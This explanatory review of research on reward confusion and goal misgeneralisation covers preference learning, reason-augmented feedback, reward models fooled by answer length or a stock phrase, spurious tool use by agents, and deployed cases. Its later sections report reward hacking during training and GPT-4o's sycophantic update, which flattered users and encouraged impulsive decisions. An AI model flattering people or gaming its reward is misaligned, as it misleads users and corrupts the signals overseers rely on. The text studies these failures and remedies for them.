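The function a network learns can depend on chance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study *reward confusion*, in which a learned reward depends on a feature that merely correlates with the one that matters. "Offline" means that the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and can't gather more.

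In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water is correlated with having reached the goal. A reward for still water fits those recordings, but an agent can collect it by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a typical form in 90% of training environments. For instance, the door the agent must reach is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during the test.

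Chen and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. In one task, the agent has to cross a row of lava. This lava was present in training, so the task tests the water confusion rather than an absent feature. Ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 on this task, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was so large because some runs learned the real goal and others learned the spurious one. An engineer whose first network worked would therefore know little about how the next one would turn out.

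The paper's method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It repeatedly picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking should be most informative about the network's weights, then asks a person for comparisons until it finds that place. The ranking implies a preference between the new trajectory and every other one on the list, so a few questions yield many labels. On the lava task, IMPEC raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The gains were small when the agent had to fetch a key, and every method did poorly when it had to go to a door. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, with p-values up to 0.1. IMPEC can choose only among recorded trajectories, so it can't help if the agent never stops away from the goal in any of them.

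### Asking people for their reasons

A person who prefers the large red box could simply say that they chose it for its size. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose a method called ReCouPLe that learns from such reasons. (This is a different group from the one that developed Masked IRL.)

A trainable network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ(τ), and a frozen language model turns the stated reason into another list, ψ (psi), of the same length. ReCouPLe splits the first list into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

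φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is the sum of two contributions, one from what the person's reason mentions and one from what it leaves out. Training requires the first contribution to explain the person's preference on its own. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the second contribution, so that it can't explain the choice.

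The main tests used a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. The test swapped the colours. With images as input, the learned rewards preferred the right trajectory this often:

| Accuracy with swapped colours | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
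| Separate network for each task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| One network for all four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| One network, reasons as an extra training signal | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

With the original colours, all of these accuracies were above 83%. The 5.3% accuracy for pulling is far worse than guessing, which means the network had learned to rely almost entirely on colour.

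Training one network on all four tasks without reasons raised the average accuracy from 32% to 71%, and ReCouPLe raised it to 99%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from combining tasks with opposite correlations. The benefit of the reasons probably depends on that reversal too. The language model was never given images of the cubes, and the network that processes the images starts out with no link between the word "larger" and size. If every large cube in training were red, the network could fully satisfy the training objective by representing redness along the direction for "larger". When the larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others, representing size along that direction is a much simpler way to fit all the tasks.

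The form of the input mattered as well. In another version, the network received the size and colour of each cube as numbers, and separate networks without reasons already averaged 81% with swapped colours. ReCouPLe's average was 88%. (The two versions also differed in the number and length of the trajectories.)

Without reasons, more comparisons of the same kind helped only modestly, as expected with correlated features. In the numerical version with two tasks, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised the accuracy for picking from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons, and from 73.3% to 91.3% with ReCouPLe. People also don't need to explain every choice. With 1,000 comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 82.0% when all of them had reasons and 78.3% when a quarter did.

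Hwang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and the reasons in these tests were synthetic. For the cubes, each reason correctly named size as the cause. The researchers acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

### Answer length and stock phrases

Reward models for chatbots, which learn from people's choices between answers, face the same problem with text. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an imperfect reward of this kind as a mixture:

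r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the answer is, s is a feature that the preference data reward but that doesn't make answers acceptable in deployment, and α is the weight the reward puts on q. Suppose α is 0.4 and s is length. If good answers are always long in training and bad ones are always short, this reward ranks every training pair correctly. But in deployment it gives a short good answer 0.4 and a long bad one 0.6.

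Many remedies require the developer to name the spurious feature first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. It divides a language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts, one meant for the causes of people's preferences and one for everything else, such as length. The reward depends only on the first part, which training also compresses as much as possible. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training adjusts the division to make this predictor fail. Another network learns to reconstruct the original summary from both parts, which helps limit the loss of information.

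The labels "causal" and "non-causal" are too strong for this procedure, which only separates information that predicts people's choices from information that doesn't. If length perfectly predicted those choices in training, the second predictor could use it, so training would push length out of the "non-causal" part and towards the part that determines the reward. Compression may then discard one of two redundant features, but the objective doesn't ensure that it keeps the causal one. The method should therefore do better when a correlation is imperfect.

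Yang and colleagues' main robustness test used an imperfect correlation. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. As a result, the phrase appeared only on the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and only on the rejected one in 4%. A model that relied on the phrase alone and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right 80% of the time, more often than any of the reward models were on the original data. In the test set, they added the phrase at random to 30% of answers.

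| Reward model | Accuracy on similar dialogues | Change due to the phrase | Accuracy on other datasets | Change due to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points | 53.9% | −5.8 points |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 66.8% | −4.0 points | 57.3% | −2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points | 61.2% | −1.1 points |

InfoRM compresses the summary without dividing it, so compression alone seems to account for most of the protection.

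On the original data, CausalRM's improvements over the standard model were smaller. For dialogue, its accuracy was 72.3% on similar data and 62.3% on other datasets, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the standard model. For maths, the corresponding figures were 70.1% and 85.6%, compared with 67.9% and 83.0%. CausalRM's scores for maths solutions also barely changed with length, whereas the other models tended to give long solutions lower scores.

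Training a language model on these rewards again showed that a reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to the results of training with it. On maths problems like those in training, the language model answered 66.9% correctly beforehand. Training raised this to 74.0% with CausalRM and 67.8% with the standard reward model, but lowered it to 48.0% with InfoRM. Yet InfoRM chose the better of two solutions 66.1% of the time, less than two points below the standard reward model. During training with InfoRM, the score it gave the language model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

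### Agents that learn the wrong cue

Even if the reward is correct, an agent can learn to act on the wrong feature. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, an irrelevant cue, such as a tag imitating a reference to a web index, appeared in every factual question but in none of the maths questions.

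The researchers then added the same cues to new maths questions, for which a web search is useless. The web-index tag raised the model's average rate of searching from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of school-level problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder ones. The final answers were often still right, because the model could ignore what it had found. Accuracy on the school-level problems fell only from 84.4% to 83.0% with the web-index tag, so a test that checked only final answers would hardly have detected the extra searches.

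Putting code-like cues on the maths questions did not cause a comparable increase in needless Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues note that the model improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, and suggest that a model learns a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points when they put the code-like cues on the factual questions. The model's earlier learning about text thus acted somewhat like a prior, making some links between cue and tool easier to learn than others.

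The strength of the correlation had a surprisingly abrupt effect. The next figures are for an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, tested on the harder maths problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Increase in needless searches |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

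At 80%, one cued question in five was a maths question, so the model learned the shortcut even though the training data contained evidence against it. The drop between 80% and 70% may not reflect a general threshold, because each figure comes from a single training run of only 30 steps.

The remedy was to reward the choice of tool directly. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The effect of the cue on searching fell to between 0 and 0.3 points. This worked because someone had already identified tool use as the behaviour to supervise. The published results for this reward are for maths questions, where an agent that had stopped searching would score just as well.

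### Training where the agent does worst

*Goal misgeneralisation* is when an agent trained on the right reward competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies it with a simulated mouse that earns a point for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese.

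If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Ordinary training maximises the average return, and it may stop improving before it corrects such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal completely whenever the share of mazes with the cheese outside the corner is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum.

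Alternatively, an adversary can choose the mazes where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is highest. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose 1% of random mazes are like this, and the adversary keeps a store of 100 mazes, replacing those with low regret whenever it finds higher-regret ones. After 10,000 random mazes, it will have found about 100 with the cheese elsewhere, enough to fill the store. The mouse then trains mostly on these mazes until it learns to follow the cheese and its regret there falls. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum loses no more than that margin under any mixture of the available mazes.

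The experiments varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, in three environments:

- In the cheese maze, ordinary training failed until the share was about 10%, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- In a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, ordinary training already worked at about 1%, and the regret-based methods worked at lower shares.
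- In a maze where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%. There, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

The failure in the third environment came from the estimate of regret. The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the adversary uses the best return the agent has achieved on that level. If the agent has never done well on a difficult level, its estimated regret is small and the adversary skips the level. With the exact best return, the most flexible adversary worked at every share above zero that the researchers tried.

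When no training levels were separating ones, the adversary had nothing to amplify, and the regret-based methods failed unless it could create separating levels by editing existing ones, such as by moving the cheese. Active learning had the same limit with maps that never contain lava. The regret-based approach also assumes that the reward is right on the rare levels. If Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that drives over lava has no regret, so the adversary does not detect the problem.

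An adversary can also search over rewards instead of levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxy rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This extends the worst-case planning of the earlier experiments to trained policies. Much like a cautious planner that relies on its prior, the method protects only as well as its choice of rewards allows.

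### Deployed systems

The evidence for this failure in neural systems still comes mainly from experiments. OpenAI has published two accounts of similar problems in its own chatbots, but neither describes quite the same failure.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

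User approval and good answers usually go together, but in this case they didn't. However, agreeableness varied in training and its weight was determined, because the ratings rewarded it and OpenAI gave them too much influence. The testing is a closer parallel. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but no pre-release evaluation specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

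OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case that fits better. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward had evidently come to favour something that can accompany playfulness, but OpenAI doesn't explain how, so we can't tell whether playfulness and mentions of creatures had been correlated in the data behind the reward.

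The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training even though the reward didn't apply there. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own answers reinforced it. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too.
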